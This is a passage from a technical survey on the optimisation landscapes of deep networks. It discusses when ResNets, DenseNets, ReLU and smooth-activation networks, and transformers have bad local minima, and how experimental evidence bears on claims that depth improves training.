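As before, n examples require at least n features at any depth. The same calculation works at finite depth L. If K, the slope of each block's correction before the factor 1/L, stays below L for every block, then every block is one-to-one, distinct inputs keep distinct states, and every critical point has zero loss. Greater depth enlarges the region of weights in which this argument holds, and in the limit the region includes all finite weights.

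A guarantee about all critical points does not determine where training ends up, because m may shrink towards zero as the weights grow. Barboni and colleagues note that the loss may then approach a positive value while the weights diverge. The network with a one-number state behaves this way on the three examples, since its loss has no critical points and cannot fall below 1/6.

The proof requires a low initial loss to rule out such divergence. Along a gradient flow that satisfies the inequality with a constant m, the weights travel a distance of at most √(2E₀/m), where E₀ is the initial loss. If this distance is smaller than the radius of a region in which m is valid, the flow never leaves the region, and the loss falls exponentially to zero. Suitable first and last layers make the initial loss low enough, and the required number of random features is polynomial in n and in the inverse of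 the smallest distance between inputs. Neither condition involves the depth. According to the paper, earlier convergence proofs for deep ResNets required widths that grow with the number of layers, so they do not extend to infinite depth.

Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024) also train the weights inside the activations in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*. The model is again a distribution of units at every depth, and the distance between two networks compares units only at the same depth. As *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains, this means units don't move between layers, which matches how people train ResNets. The weights need not vary smoothly with depth, so the theory allows independent random weights in every layer.

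Bad critical points reappear in this more realistic model, as one would expect from the switched-off blocks. Barboni and colleagues write that the loss may have saddle points when the units at each depth are not sufficiently spread out. They therefore prove convergence only from well-chosen starting points. Gradient flow converges to a global minimum if the initial loss is low enough and the initial distribution has enough features, though a finite number suffices. They report that Isobe proved a stronger result in 2023, that every critical point is a global minimum, but for analytic features and a loss with an added penalty. With a penalty, a global minimum need not have a training loss close to zero.

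### Do trained networks resemble the limit?

The theorems above apply to a real network only if it behaves like its limit. Peyré stresses that the factor 1/L is a modelling choice and that many practical ResNets lack it. Independent random weights do not approach a smooth function of depth as L grows, and other scalings lead to other limits.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, examined the factor that multiplies each block. Without it, expanding the network into terms that pass through one block, two blocks and so on gives 2^L terms, and the output can explode unless the network has normalisation layers. With the factor 1/L, they trained networks with thousands of layers without normalisation, but a factor close to 1/√L consistently gave better test accuracy. At the start of training, when the weights are independent and random with average zero, the corrections from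 different blocks partly cancel, so their sum grows like √L. Multiplying by 1/√L keeps the sum at a moderate size, while multiplying by 1/L shrinks it towards zero as L grows.

*Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs* (2023) proves that if a network's initial weights do vary smoothly with depth, so that it starts as a discretised differential equation, it remains one for any finite training time. If the blocks have two layers and a width proportional to the number of examples, a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds, which extends the result to unlimited training time and gives convergence to a global minimum. Barboni and colleagues object that this initialisation is not the usual one, because practitioners initialise each layer independently.

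In *What Extra Euler Steps Reveal About Residual Networks*, Grimalt (2026) tested trained image networks by replacing each block with 128 smaller steps that use the same weights. This reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, while interpolating between the weights of neighbouring blocks reduced it by 8 to 23 points. Each block behaves like a differential equation of its own, but the sequence of blocks does not behave like one equation whose weights change smoothly. Theorems that assume weights vary smoothly with depth, including those of Lu and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues, therefore do not describe these networks. *Convergence and Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks* (2022) described the theoretical foundations for networks of fixed width and large but finite depth as "widely open".

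### One complex weight

Peyré's post also presents a small network whose loss surface one can work out exactly at every depth, and credits the analysis to Raphaël Barboni. The network is linear and acts on points of the plane, and all its blocks share one matrix, which rotates and rescales the plane. Multiplication by a complex number z does the same, so the network with L blocks multiplies its input by

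p = (1 + z/L)^L.

For the input 1 and any nonzero complex target c, the loss is |F(z)|², where F(z) = (1 + z/L)^L − c.

All local minima of this loss have zero loss, by the minimum-modulus principle. The principle states that the absolute value of a non-constant polynomial in a complex variable can have a local minimum only where the polynomial is zero. To see why, suppose F(z₀) is not zero and expand F around z₀:

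F(z₀ + δ) = F(z₀) + aδᵏ + higher powers of δ,

where a is the first nonzero coefficient after the constant. Multiplying δ by a complex number of size 1 turns aδᵏ in any desired direction. We can therefore point it straight at −F(z₀), and for small δ the absolute value of F falls. So z₀ is not a local minimum.

The zeros of F are the L points where (1 + z/L)^L = c, evenly spaced on a circle centered at z = −L. For example, with eight blocks and |c| = 1, there are eight global minima, all at distance 8 from −8.

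The centre of the circle, z = −L, is the only critical point where the loss is not zero, because the derivative of the output, (1 + z/L)^(L−1), vanishes only there. The output at this point is 0 and the loss is |c|². By the argument above, the point is a saddle, and it gets flatter as the network gets deeper. At a distance of 1 from it, the derivative has size (1/L)^(L−1), which is ½ for L = 2 and about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for L = 8. With |c| = 1, gradient flow that starts at this distance in the eight-block network takes about 175,000 units of training time to escape the saddle, even in the most favourable direction.

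How much this matters depends on where training starts. Under gradient flow,

dF/ds = −2|F′|² F,

where s is training time and F′ is the derivative of F. The error F always shrinks towards zero without changing direction, so the output p moves along the straight line from its starting value to the target. The loss falls at the rate 4|F′|² = 4|p|^(2−2/L) relative to its current value. Training is slow only while the output is close to 0.

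Training starts at z = 0, where the network is the identity and its output is 1. If the target is i, the straight line from 1 to i stays at least 1/√2 from 0, so at every depth the loss is at most 2e^(−2s), which falls below 0.0001 after about 5 units of time. If the target is −1, the line passes through 0. The flow then approaches the saddle, and the loss falls from 4 towards 1 but no lower, although any start with a slightly different direction of error gets past the saddle.

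In the linear network without skip connections, with loss (w₁w₂⋯wₖ − 1)², the flat saddle was at the origin, near where training with small initial weights begins. The skip connections here move it to a distance of L from the starting point z = 0. In the limit of infinite depth, the output is eᶻ, whose derivative is never zero, so there is no saddle. The loss still flattens out as z → −∞, where it approaches |c|². With the target c = −1, the limiting flow started at z = 0 moves towards −∞ forever.

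The argument does not extend to nonlinear networks with several training examples, because their loss is a sum of several squared absolute values, which can have local minima above zero. For example, |z|² + |z − 1|² has its only minimum at z = ½, where it equals ½. In the linear network, using several examples only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so every local minimum at every depth still reaches the best fit that multiplication by a complex number allows.

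## Ordinary architectures: where bad local minima remain

The counterexample to the MCN theorem depends on how MCN layers combine an exponential with a maximum, so it does not settle whether ordinary networks have bad local minima. Fully connected networks with ReLU or a similar activation have them at every depth and for nearly every data set, which rules out a guarantee that every local minimum has near-zero loss. Smooth activations and skip connections help in some cases. None of the results below settles the question for transformers, the networks behind current language models.

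### Activations with a straight segment

A ReLU is linear on each side of its kink. If every unit in a network stays on one side of its kink for all the training data, the network has a local minimum wherever it computes the best linear function plus a constant, as in the earlier ResNet example with all units off. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* that this local minimum is almost always bad.

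Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1 again, and a network with two hidden ReLU units. The construction in the paper gives

f(x) = 1 · max(0·x + 5/3, 0) + 0 · max(0·x + 1, 0) − 1,

which equals 2/3 on every example. The loss is 2/9, the lowest that any straight line can reach. Both units are on by a wide margin, so this is a local minimum. The same network can also compute max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) = |x|, which fits the data exactly.

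The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least two units, one output and the square loss. It requires that the inputs be distinct and that no linear function plus a constant fit the targets exactly, which is true of nearly all real data. Two units are necessary because, on the six-example data set from the section on skip connections, a single ReLU unit cannot fit better than the straight line. The corresponding point there is therefore a global minimum.

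A network can have a bad local minimum even when its activation is almost linear. Suppose the activation has slope 1 for negative inputs and 1 + ε for positive ones, so that h(t) = t + ε·max(t, 0). Then h(x) + h(−x) = ε|x|, and a network with readout weights 1/ε fits the three examples exactly. The straight-line solution is still a local minimum, with loss 2/9. When ε = 0, the network is linear and that solution is a global minimum. The guarantee for linear networks therefore fails for activations arbitrarily close to linear.

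*On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (Christof and Kowalczyk, 2022) extends the result to networks of any depth with one output and at least two units in every hidden layer. The activations can be any continuous, non-polynomial functions that are linear with nonzero slope on some interval, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU. The loss must be differentiable, with a gradient that is zero only where the outputs equal the targets. There must also be an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) that attains the lowest loss of any affine function. If that function does not fit the data exactly, the network has local minima with the same loss, and all of them are bad.

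One constructs such a minimum by passing the linear function through a single unit in each layer, scaled down enough that every unit stays on its straight segment, and scaling it back up in the readout. It is harder to show that the network can do better. Let rᵢ be the slope of the loss at the output on example i. The second unit in each layer can form a separate chain that computes a function g, so the network can output the linear function plus a small multiple s of g. To first order, this changes the loss by (s/n)·Σᵢ rᵢg(xᵢ). If this sum were zero for every g that such a chain can compute, it would also be zero for all weighted sums of these functions. By the universal approximation theorem, those weighted sums can come arbitrarily close to any values on the training inputs, so every rᵢ would be zero. But some rᵢ is not zero, because the linear function does not fit the data, so adding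 a small multiple of some g lowers the loss.

Every such ReLU network therefore has a local minimum with loss 2/9 on the three examples above, whatever its depth and width. So no depth D satisfies the near-zero guarantee when ε is below 2/9.

In a network with m weights and d inputs, these minima include a set of dimension at least m − d − 1. For example, a network with one input and 100 hidden layers of 10 units has 10,921 weights, so the set has dimension at least 10,919. If the activation in some layer also has a flat segment, as ReLU does, networks of any width have bad local minima with the same loss as the best constant prediction, and these include a set of dimension at least m − 1.

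Christof and Kowalczyk add that, for the square loss, the gap between a bad local minimum and the global minimum can be arbitrarily large, and that penalising large weights does not in general remove these bad minima. They also outline how to extend the argument to several outputs and to residual networks, but do not give the details.

### Smooth activations and duplicated units

The sigmoid, tanh and Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, have no straight segments. The negative results for such activations are weaker. Yun and colleagues constructed a small data set on which a network with sigmoid, tanh or several other activations has a bad local minimum even though it can fit the data exactly. They did not prove that this happens for nearly all data.

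Networks with these activations can have bad local minima even when a layer is very wide. Nguyen and Hein had conjectured that a deep sigmoid network has none if one layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples and no later layer is wider than the one before it. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018) disproved the conjecture with a construction that goes back to Fukumizu and Amari.

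The construction duplicates a hidden unit. Suppose a small network is at a local minimum, and one of its units contributes a·σ(w·x) to the output. Replace this unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights w and the outgoing weights γa and (1 − γ)a. The function is unchanged for every γ, and the gradient of the loss is still zero. If one now moves the incoming weights of the two copies apart by a small vector u, keeping their weighted average fixed, the loss changes to second order by

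½ γ(1 − γ) · uᵀBu,

where B is the average over the examples of rᵢ·a·σ″(w·xᵢ)·xᵢxᵢᵀ and σ″ is the second derivative of the activation. If uᵀBu is positive for every nonzero u, moving the copies apart raises the loss whenever γ lies between 0 and 1, and those points can be local minima. If uᵀBu is always negative, the same holds for γ outside that interval. If it takes both signs, every γ strictly between 0 and 1 or outside that interval gives a saddle point.

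Duplicated units also explain why the wide-layer theorems do not apply at these points. Two copies of a unit produce identical columns in the feature matrix, so a layer with more units than training examples can still have a low-rank feature matrix. The theorems hold for almost all weights, and these points are among the exceptions.

A network can escape from such a minimum without its loss ever rising. Petzka and Sminchisescu illustrate this with the function x²(1 − y²). Every point with x = 0 and y between −1 and 1 is a local minimum with value 0. From (0, 0) one can move to (0, 2) without changing the value, and then to (1, 2), where the value is −3. Likewise, one can change γ without changing the loss until the point becomes a saddle, and then descend. Petzka and Sminchisescu prove that every bad local minimum belongs to a connected set of minima that can be escaped in this way if some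 layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, layer widths never increase after it, the loss is the square loss and the activation is similar to the sigmoid.

Gradient descent can get stuck on the flat set, because it stops wherever the gradient is zero. The noise in stochastic gradient descent can move the weights along the set, and Petzka and Sminchisescu expect them to escape eventually. They also found that duplicating a unit in a deeper layer seems to produce a saddle point more often than a local minimum, which is rare.

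Adding a unit with outgoing weight zero has a different effect from splitting an existing unit. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting*, studied networks with analytic, non-polynomial activations and no bias terms. They added such units to a network with one hidden layer, at a point with zero gradient and positive loss. For almost all choices of the new units' incoming weights, the gradient becomes nonzero, and for the rest the point is a saddle. The theorem requires that no input be zero and that no two inputs be equal or opposite.

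The reason is the same as for the penalised exponential unit. At a local minimum, the slope in the outgoing weight, which is proportional to Σᵢ rᵢσ(w′·xᵢ), would have to be zero for all incoming weights w′ in a small region. An analytic function that is zero on a region is zero everywhere, and this one is not. But for a ReLU unit with a trained constant, the sum is zero throughout any region where the unit is off on every example, or where it is on for every example and the network already has the best linear fit. The ReLU's straight segments thus create bad local minima that smooth activations avoid in this situation. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the corresponding sets of weights contain saddle points.

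Experiments on small networks suggest that training can end at minima with duplicated units, mainly in networks without added constants. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, between 10% and 30% of runs with one to five hidden units and no constants ended at such a minimum. Almost all of these minima disappeared when the networks had constants.

More common were channels that run alongside the lines of duplicated units. In a channel, the incoming weights of two units approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without bound in opposite directions. Their difference then approximates a derivative, since

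(σ(t + ε) − σ(t − ε))/(2ε) → σ′(t) as ε → 0,

so the pair computes a function that neither unit could compute alone. The loss keeps falling very slowly, and without close inspection the run looks as if it had settled at an ordinary flat minimum. The final losses in channels resembled those at finite minima, so in these experiments divergence was not a sign of failure.

### Extra layers keep the old minima

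A bad local minimum of a shallow fully connected ReLU network reappears in deeper ones. In *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2022) insert a layer whose units all stay on a straight segment of the activation for every training example, and adjust the next layer to undo its effect. The new layer must be at least as wide as the narrower of its two neighbours. They prove that the deeper network has the same outputs on the training set as the shallow one, and that points of zero gradient still have zero gradient.

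They also describe local minima turning into strict saddle points, from which the loss curves downwards in some direction. This cannot happen at the points they construct if the activation function's segment is exactly straight. After any sufficiently small change to the weights, the inserted layer is still linear plus a constant on the training data, so the deeper network has the same outputs as the shallow network at some weights near its local minimum, where the loss is no lower. Each local minimum of the shallow network therefore gives local minima of the deeper one with the same loss. Tanh, which their experiments include, is only approximately straight near zero, and its slight curvature can allow the loss to decrease.

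The same paper contains some evidence that training passes near these shared points. Networks with 3, 4 and 5 hidden layers stalled at almost the same loss values when trained on Iris, a data set of flower measurements. Bai and colleagues also prove that adding training examples shrinks the set of weights that correspond to a given shallow network, because the inserted layer has to act linearly on more inputs.

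Widening a network does not remove its local minima if the activation has a flat segment. In *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Jentzen and Riekert (2024) proved that every local minimum of such a network reappears in all larger architectures as a local minimum that computes the same function. The inputs to the extra units can lie in the flat segment, so those units contribute only a constant.

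*Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) left open whether the landscapes of residual networks of different depths are related in this way. They are for ReLU blocks with trained constants and no normalisation. A block that computes h + V·max(Uh + b, 0) passes h on unchanged if b is negative enough to switch off all its units on the training data. This remains true after small changes to any weights, so the deeper network again has the same outputs as the shallower one at nearby weights. Adding such blocks to a ReLU ResNet therefore preserves every local minimum, with the same loss. A comparison guarantee can still hold, because the skip connection preserves the input.

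Without skip connections, inactive units do more damage. If all units in one hidden layer are off on every example, the layers above it receive the same vector each time, so the network gives every example the same output. The gradient is zero for that layer and all layers below it. Gradient descent can adjust only the layers above, which changes the shared output but cannot make it differ between examples. On the three examples, the loss therefore stays at 2/9 or higher. Each additional layer is another place where this can happen.

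### Training that misses the global minimum

A random start is very likely to cause this failure in a deep, narrow network. Suppose each hidden layer has two ReLU units, and all weights and constants are independent and symmetric around zero. From the second hidden layer on, a layer receives no negative numbers, so it is off if its four weights and two constants are all negative, which has probability 1/64. In a network with 1,000 hidden layers, the chance that none of the last 999 starts out this way is about 1 in 7 million. With ten units per layer, all 110 weights and constants would have to be negative, which has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³⁴ per layer. Other combinations of weights can also switch a layer off, but width clearly makes this failure less likely.

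*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about fully connected networks. If the activation has a flat segment and the best prediction depends on the input, training has a positive probability of never reaching the lowest possible expected loss. This holds for any number and width of hidden layers and for common variants of stochastic gradient descent, including Adam, which adapts the step size of each weight. If the activation is never negative and is flat for all sufficiently negative inputs, the probability of this failure tends to 1 as depth grows much faster than width. Growing depth is enough if the width is fixed, but if the width also grows, depth must grow faster than every exponential in the square of the width. The theorem concerns the expected loss on new data, not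 the training loss.

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, prove that when deep ReLU networks are trained with the square loss, the probability of reaching the lowest training loss tends to 0 as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper, whatever the learning rates. For wide layers, the proof shows that at least three units in the first hidden layer probably output zero for every possible input from the start. Their gradients are zero, so they stay that way, and the best network with three such units has a strictly higher loss than the best network without them.

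The theorem is compatible with training that works well, as Do and colleagues emphasise, because a network that effectively loses three units may reach a loss only slightly above the global minimum. They assume that the network cannot fit the training data exactly. A sufficiently wide ReLU network can fit any finite set of distinct inputs, so for this assumption to hold in wide networks, the number of examples has to grow with the network. The theorem therefore does not address the near-zero claim, in which the data stay fixed while the depth grows.

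The required width can also be very large. With a single input between −1 and 1 and standard normal weight w and constant b, a unit is off on the whole interval if b < −|w|, which has probability ¼. With ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, the constant must be below minus the sum of the ten absolute weights, which has probability less than 1 in 70,000. A layer would therefore need more than 200,000 units to have three such units on average. More units will be off on every training example, since the examples do not fill the region.

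Jentzen and Riekert had earlier proved the result for the expected loss of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming that no such network equals the target exactly. They also showed that these networks have local minima with many different loss values. In simplified settings, such as networks with one input where only the biases are trained, other researchers have proved that gradient methods reach local minima whose loss approaches the optimum as the network gets wider. Training can therefore miss the global minimum and still reach a low loss, and a theorem that explains successful training has to allow for this.

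### A skip connection that removes bad minima

In one narrow setting, a skip connection does more than keep the loss at or below that of a linear model. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, one output and no added constants. A student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network of the same type. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the loss is the expected squared error over these inputs.

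Every local minimum at which the student has no negative outgoing weights has zero loss, provided that the student has at least as many units as the teacher and both networks have a trained linear connection from input to output. The teacher's outgoing weights must also be positive, and the incoming weight vectors of its units must lie in one plane, though the inputs can have any number of coordinates. The researchers used AI to find the proof, and a computer has checked it.

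Without the linear connection, the conclusion is false. If the teacher has three units whose incoming weight vectors point at 0°, 150° and 240° in the plane, the student has a bad local minimum at every width of three or more.

The proof starts from the identity

max(z, 0) = ½|z| + ½z.

A ReLU network is thus a network of absolute values plus a linear function. For normally distributed inputs the two parts are uncorrelated, so the loss separates into one term for the absolute values and one for the linear mismatch between student and teacher. In the plain network the same weights have to reduce both terms, and this conflict can produce a bad minimum. The linear connection can remove the mismatch for any choice of the other weights, which leaves only the first term. The rest of the proof shows that this term has no bad local minima under the stated conditions.

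This setting excludes the traps described above because, without an added constant, a unit with nonzero incoming weights is on for exactly half of all normally distributed inputs, so it can be neither always on nor always off. Zimmermann and colleagues prove a weaker result for finite data. If the inputs are close enough to normally distributed, any point with no negative outgoing weights that has the lowest loss within a fixed radius has zero loss. How close the inputs must be depends on the radius. Ordinary local minima, which may have the lowest loss only within a smaller radius, may still be bad.

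They conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary. They also note that it is unknown how a trained linear connection affects the landscape of deep networks, because the proof relies on a formula for pairs of units that has no counterpart in deeper networks.

### The MCN conditions in ResNets, DenseNets and transformers

Common architectures meet few of the conditions that Xie and colleagues assume for MCNs. The table describes typical versions trained for classification or, for transformers, to predict the next word.

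| Condition | ResNets | DenseNets | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex loss | no, cross-entropy | no, cross-entropy | no, cross-entropy |
| Exponential unit | no | no | only inside softmax |
| Direct connection from the raw input to every layer | no, only a running sum | no, only from earlier layers in the same block | no, only a running sum |
| Last two states of equal width | usually | no, they grow | yes |
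| Fixed, injective readout | trained, usually not injective | trained, usually not injective | trained, can be injective |
| No normalisation | no | no | no |
| No weight penalty | usually has one | usually has one | usually has one |

Meeting the conditions would not be enough, because the MCN theorem is false. But each condition matters for some valid theorem, and some are harder to meet than others.

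The loss is the easiest to change, since one can train all three architectures on regression problems with the square loss.

ResNets and DenseNets have no exponential units. A transformer does compute exponentials, in the attention layers that combine information from different positions in a text. The proof for a penalised exponential unit relies on the derivative of exp(w·x) with respect to a weight being exp(w·x) times a coordinate of x. In attention, softmax divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so changing one score also changes the denominator, and the derivative no longer has this form. The attention weights also depend on the current states, and the raw input affects them only through those states.

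Direct input connections matter because they guarantee that distinct examples stay distinct at every depth. Xie and colleagues call them unnecessary in traditional networks but very important for their theorem. The raw input may not be recoverable from a ResNet's running sum. A DenseNet keeps earlier outputs separate within a block, but compression between blocks can lose information. Longer skip connections could restore access to the input, which would support a comparison with linear models, but they would not supply the penalised exponential units that remove bad minima.

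Such connections also would not remove the bad local minimum where every hidden unit is off and the network computes the best straight-line fit to the data. Both a simplified DenseNet and a ResNet have this minimum at every depth.

Typical image classifiers and language models fail different readout conditions. An image classifier's readout can usually produce any combination of scores but, as noted earlier, is not injective. A language model's readout can be injective but typically cannot produce every combination of scores. For example, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) maps a state of 768 numbers to scores for 50,257 possible tokens (words or parts of words). The argument with exponential units requires every combination to be possible, so in a language model like this one would have to add the units at the output, one for each token.

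Batch normalisation does not by itself remove bad local minima. It normalises each unit's values to average 0 and variance 1 over the batch, then applies a trained scale and a trained shift. Among n numbers with average 0 and variance 1, none can exceed √(n − 1) in absolute value. If the whole training set forms one batch, a sufficiently negative shift therefore switches a ReLU off on every example, and a sufficiently positive one keeps it on. But Bai and colleagues found that batch normalisation helps training avoid the points inherited from shallower networks, because it makes layers less likely to behave linearly. It may therefore make the bad minima harder to reach, even though they still exist.

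Transformers instead use layer normalisation, which rescales each example's state separately. This operation is not linear on the training set, so the straight-line construction does not carry over. ReLU units in the layers between the attention layers can still be inactive if those layers have trained bias terms, but GELU units never switch off completely.

A weight penalty creates a new bad local minimum in deep networks without skip connections. Suppose a ReLU network with k weight matrices is trained on a convex loss plus λ times the sum of the squared entries of those matrices, with the constants unpenalised. The local minimum occurs where all the matrices are zero and the last constant gives the best constant prediction. If the matrices change by amounts of size δ, the outputs on two different examples can differ only by an amount of order δᵏ, because any information about the input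 has to pass through all k matrices. The loss can therefore fall by at most an amount of order δᵏ, while the penalty rises by an amount of order δ². For k ≥ 3 and small enough δ, the penalty rises by more than the loss falls, however small λ is, so a network that gives every input the same output is a local minimum of the penalised objective.

In a residual network of any depth, skip connections provide a path from input to output through only the first and last matrices, so the possible gain is also of order δ². If the inputs and targets are linearly correlated and λ is small enough, the loss can fall, and the point is not a local minimum. This does not guarantee that the training loss will get near zero.

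Positive landscape results for attention cover much simpler models than a transformer. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a classifier for data from a mixture of normal distributions, trained with the expected logistic loss. In terms of certain "effective" parameters, its output is

w·x + b + r·σ(s₀ + s·x).

For fixed s, the loss is convex in w, b and r. In the case the lemma covers, a linear classifier with r = 0 attains the lowest loss. Therefore, every point where the gradient in the effective parameters is zero is a global minimum. The argument resembles the comparison with linear models for residual blocks, and it proves global optimality only because a linear model is optimal here.

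The attention layer's actual weights determine the effective parameters indirectly, and according to the paper, the favourable landscape does not automatically carry over to those weights. This is the same difficulty as in the two-weight example. Depth plays no role in the result.

None of these theorems guarantees near-zero training loss for the kinds of ResNet, DenseNet or transformer that people train. The constructions above show that such a guarantee would be false for ReLU ResNets and DenseNets without normalisation. For a full transformer with several attention layers, layer normalisation and GELU units, these results give neither a guarantee nor a counterexample.

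## What training reaches as depth grows

Experiments can show whether deeper networks reach a lower training loss in practice, although each training run ends at one point of the loss surface, while a theorem about local minima covers every point. Whether they do depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the step size.

### Deeper networks that train worse

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared convolutional networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The plain networks, which had no skip connections, got worse as they got deeper. The 56-layer network had higher training and test error than the 20-layer one, and a 110-layer network had an error above 60%. On ImageNet, a 34-layer plain network had higher training error than an 18-layer one throughout training.

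Overfitting does not explain the deeper network's higher training error, because it would raise only the test error. Lack of capacity does not explain it either. One can copy the layers of a trained 20-layer network into a 56-layer one and set the other 36 layers to pass their input on unchanged. The deeper network then makes the same errors as the shallow one, so weights at least as good as the shallow network's exist, but training did not find them.

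He and colleagues then added a skip connection around every two layers, which adds no weights. This made little difference on ImageNet at 18 layers, where validation error was 27.94% without skip connections and 27.88% with them. At 34 layers, the plain network's error rose to 28.54%, while the residual network's fell to 25.03%. The residual network also had a lower training error than the plain one. On CIFAR-10, the test error of the residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110. A residual network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, which they attributed to overfitting.

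He et al. thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be why the deep plain networks trained poorly, because the networks used batch normalisation and their gradients had healthy norms. They conjectured instead that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly. Training for three times as many iterations did not remove the problem, and they left its cause to future work.

These measurements do not show whether the plain networks were stuck near a bad local minimum. The healthy gradients are only weak evidence against it, because training computes gradients on small batches of images, and those gradients can be large even where the gradient of the full loss is zero.

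The same pattern can appear in a network with no bad local minima. One example is the linear network with one unit per layer and loss (w₁w₂⋯wₖ − 1)², trained by gradient descent with very small steps from a starting value of ½ for every weight. The loss gets close to zero after about 16 units of training time with 10 layers, and after about 7,300 units with 20 layers. If we stopped both runs at time 100, the 20-layer network would still have a loss of almost exactly 1, and tripling its training time would make no visible difference.

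*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) measured the effect in simplified networks, averaging over ten random starts. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 in plain networks (a factor of 3.5) and from 0.055 to 0.083 in residual ones (a factor of 1.5). Some of the gap may reflect slower training, because training stopped after a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data) and the 44-layer plain networks used a tenth of the learning rate of the others, as larger rates did not work.

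### The MCN experiments

Xie and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation of why deeper networks usually train better. To test it, they trained networks with 6 to 11 weight layers on CIFAR-10. They compared a baseline, a reduced version of VGG, with a version in which MCN blocks replaced the convolutional layers after the third of five pooling steps. Both used batch normalisation and ReLU, and trained for 250 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001. The MCN version's training loss fell with every added layer and was much lower than the baseline's. Its test accuracy also rose with depth, while the baseline's did not rise steadily.

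However, most of the added layers were not MCN layers. The paper's appendix lists two MCN blocks in the 6-layer network, three in the 7-layer network, and four in each network with 8 to 11 layers. Beyond 8 layers, the added layers are ordinary convolutions near the input, so the falling loss there cannot reflect the kind of depth that the theorem covers.

The networks are also too shallow to test whether MCN avoids the degradation that He and colleagues found. Their 18-layer plain network trained about as well as the residual one, and degradation appeared only in deeper networks.

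The paper counts 8,064 weights per MCN block and fewer than 50,000 in the whole 11-layer network. It counts each 3 × 3 filter once, but a filter in an ordinary convolution has separate weights for every input channel. The first MCN block receives 256 channels, so it has 256 × 8,064 weights, or about 2.1 million. The training set requires only 500,000 output values, ten scores for each of 50,000 images. Networks with this many weights can often fit their training data, so a low training loss is unsurprising at any of these depths.

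In a second set of experiments, Xie and colleagues added either two MCN blocks or two ordinary convolutional layers to the end of established image networks. They then trained either the whole network or only the added part. CIFAR-100 is a similar data set with 100 classes. The table gives the training loss, with test accuracy in brackets.

| Data and original network | Original alone | Two convolutions, full training | Two convolutions, original frozen | Two MCN blocks, full training | Two MCN blocks, original frozen |
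|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.0016 (92.0%) | 0.0013 (92.4%) | 0.0015 (92.1%) | 0.0010 (92.8%) | 0.0011 (92.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.0013 (92.7%) | 0.0011 (93.5%) | 0.0012 (93.1%) | 0.0009 (93.7%) | 0.0009 (93.8%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 0.0020 (76.15%) | 0.0014 (76.58%) | 0.0015 (76.48%) | 0.0009 (76.95%) | 0.0009 (76.87%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNeXt29 | 0.0056 (80.71%) | 0.0051 (80.78%) | 0.0054 (80.69%) | 0.0008 (82.31%) | 0.0011 (81.41%) |

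The MCN blocks gave the lowest training loss in every row, and the gain was largest for ResNeXt29, a variant of ResNet. But the original networks had already reached a training loss close to zero, so there was hardly a bad minimum for the blocks to remove. Ordinary convolutions also lowered the loss in every row. An MCN block contains four convolutions, so two blocks may have had more weights than two ordinary layers. The tables give one number per setting with no measure of spread, so differences of a few ten-thousandths are hard to interpret.

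The runs probably did not end at local minima. The networks finish with a softmax, so the loss is presumably cross-entropy, which is not strongly convex. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so an average loss of 0.001 over 50,000 images means at most 72 images are misclassified. As noted earlier, a network that classifies every training image correctly cannot be at a local minimum of this loss unless there is a weight penalty. Xie and colleagues conclude that the absence of bad local minima should be a primary cause of MCN's good performance, but the experiments show only that a larger or differently built network reached a slightly lower loss.

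### The projection formula in trained networks

Kawaguchi and colleagues evaluated their projection formula on fully connected ReLU networks of many widths and depths. They used a synthetic data set of 5,000 examples, labelled by a network with seven hidden layers of 50 tanh units. They also used 10,000-image samples from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), which they cropped and shrank to small greyscale images. They computed the formula at random initial weights and again after 40 epochs of training. Its value tended to fall towards zero as the networks got wider or deeper, and it also fell during training.

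The formula equals the training loss only where the gradient is zero. The gradient is not zero at random weights and may not be zero after 40 epochs. Where it is not zero, the formula gives only a lower bound, which can be far below the loss. For example, if a model outputs a single weight w and the target is 1, the formula gives 0 for every w, although the loss is ½(w − 1)².

The experiment therefore measured how much of the targets the derivative columns can reach. Kawaguchi and colleagues were concerned that training might make the columns redundant, so that extra layers would add no new directions, but this did not happen in these networks. They describe the results as partial support for their view that depth and width improve local minima.

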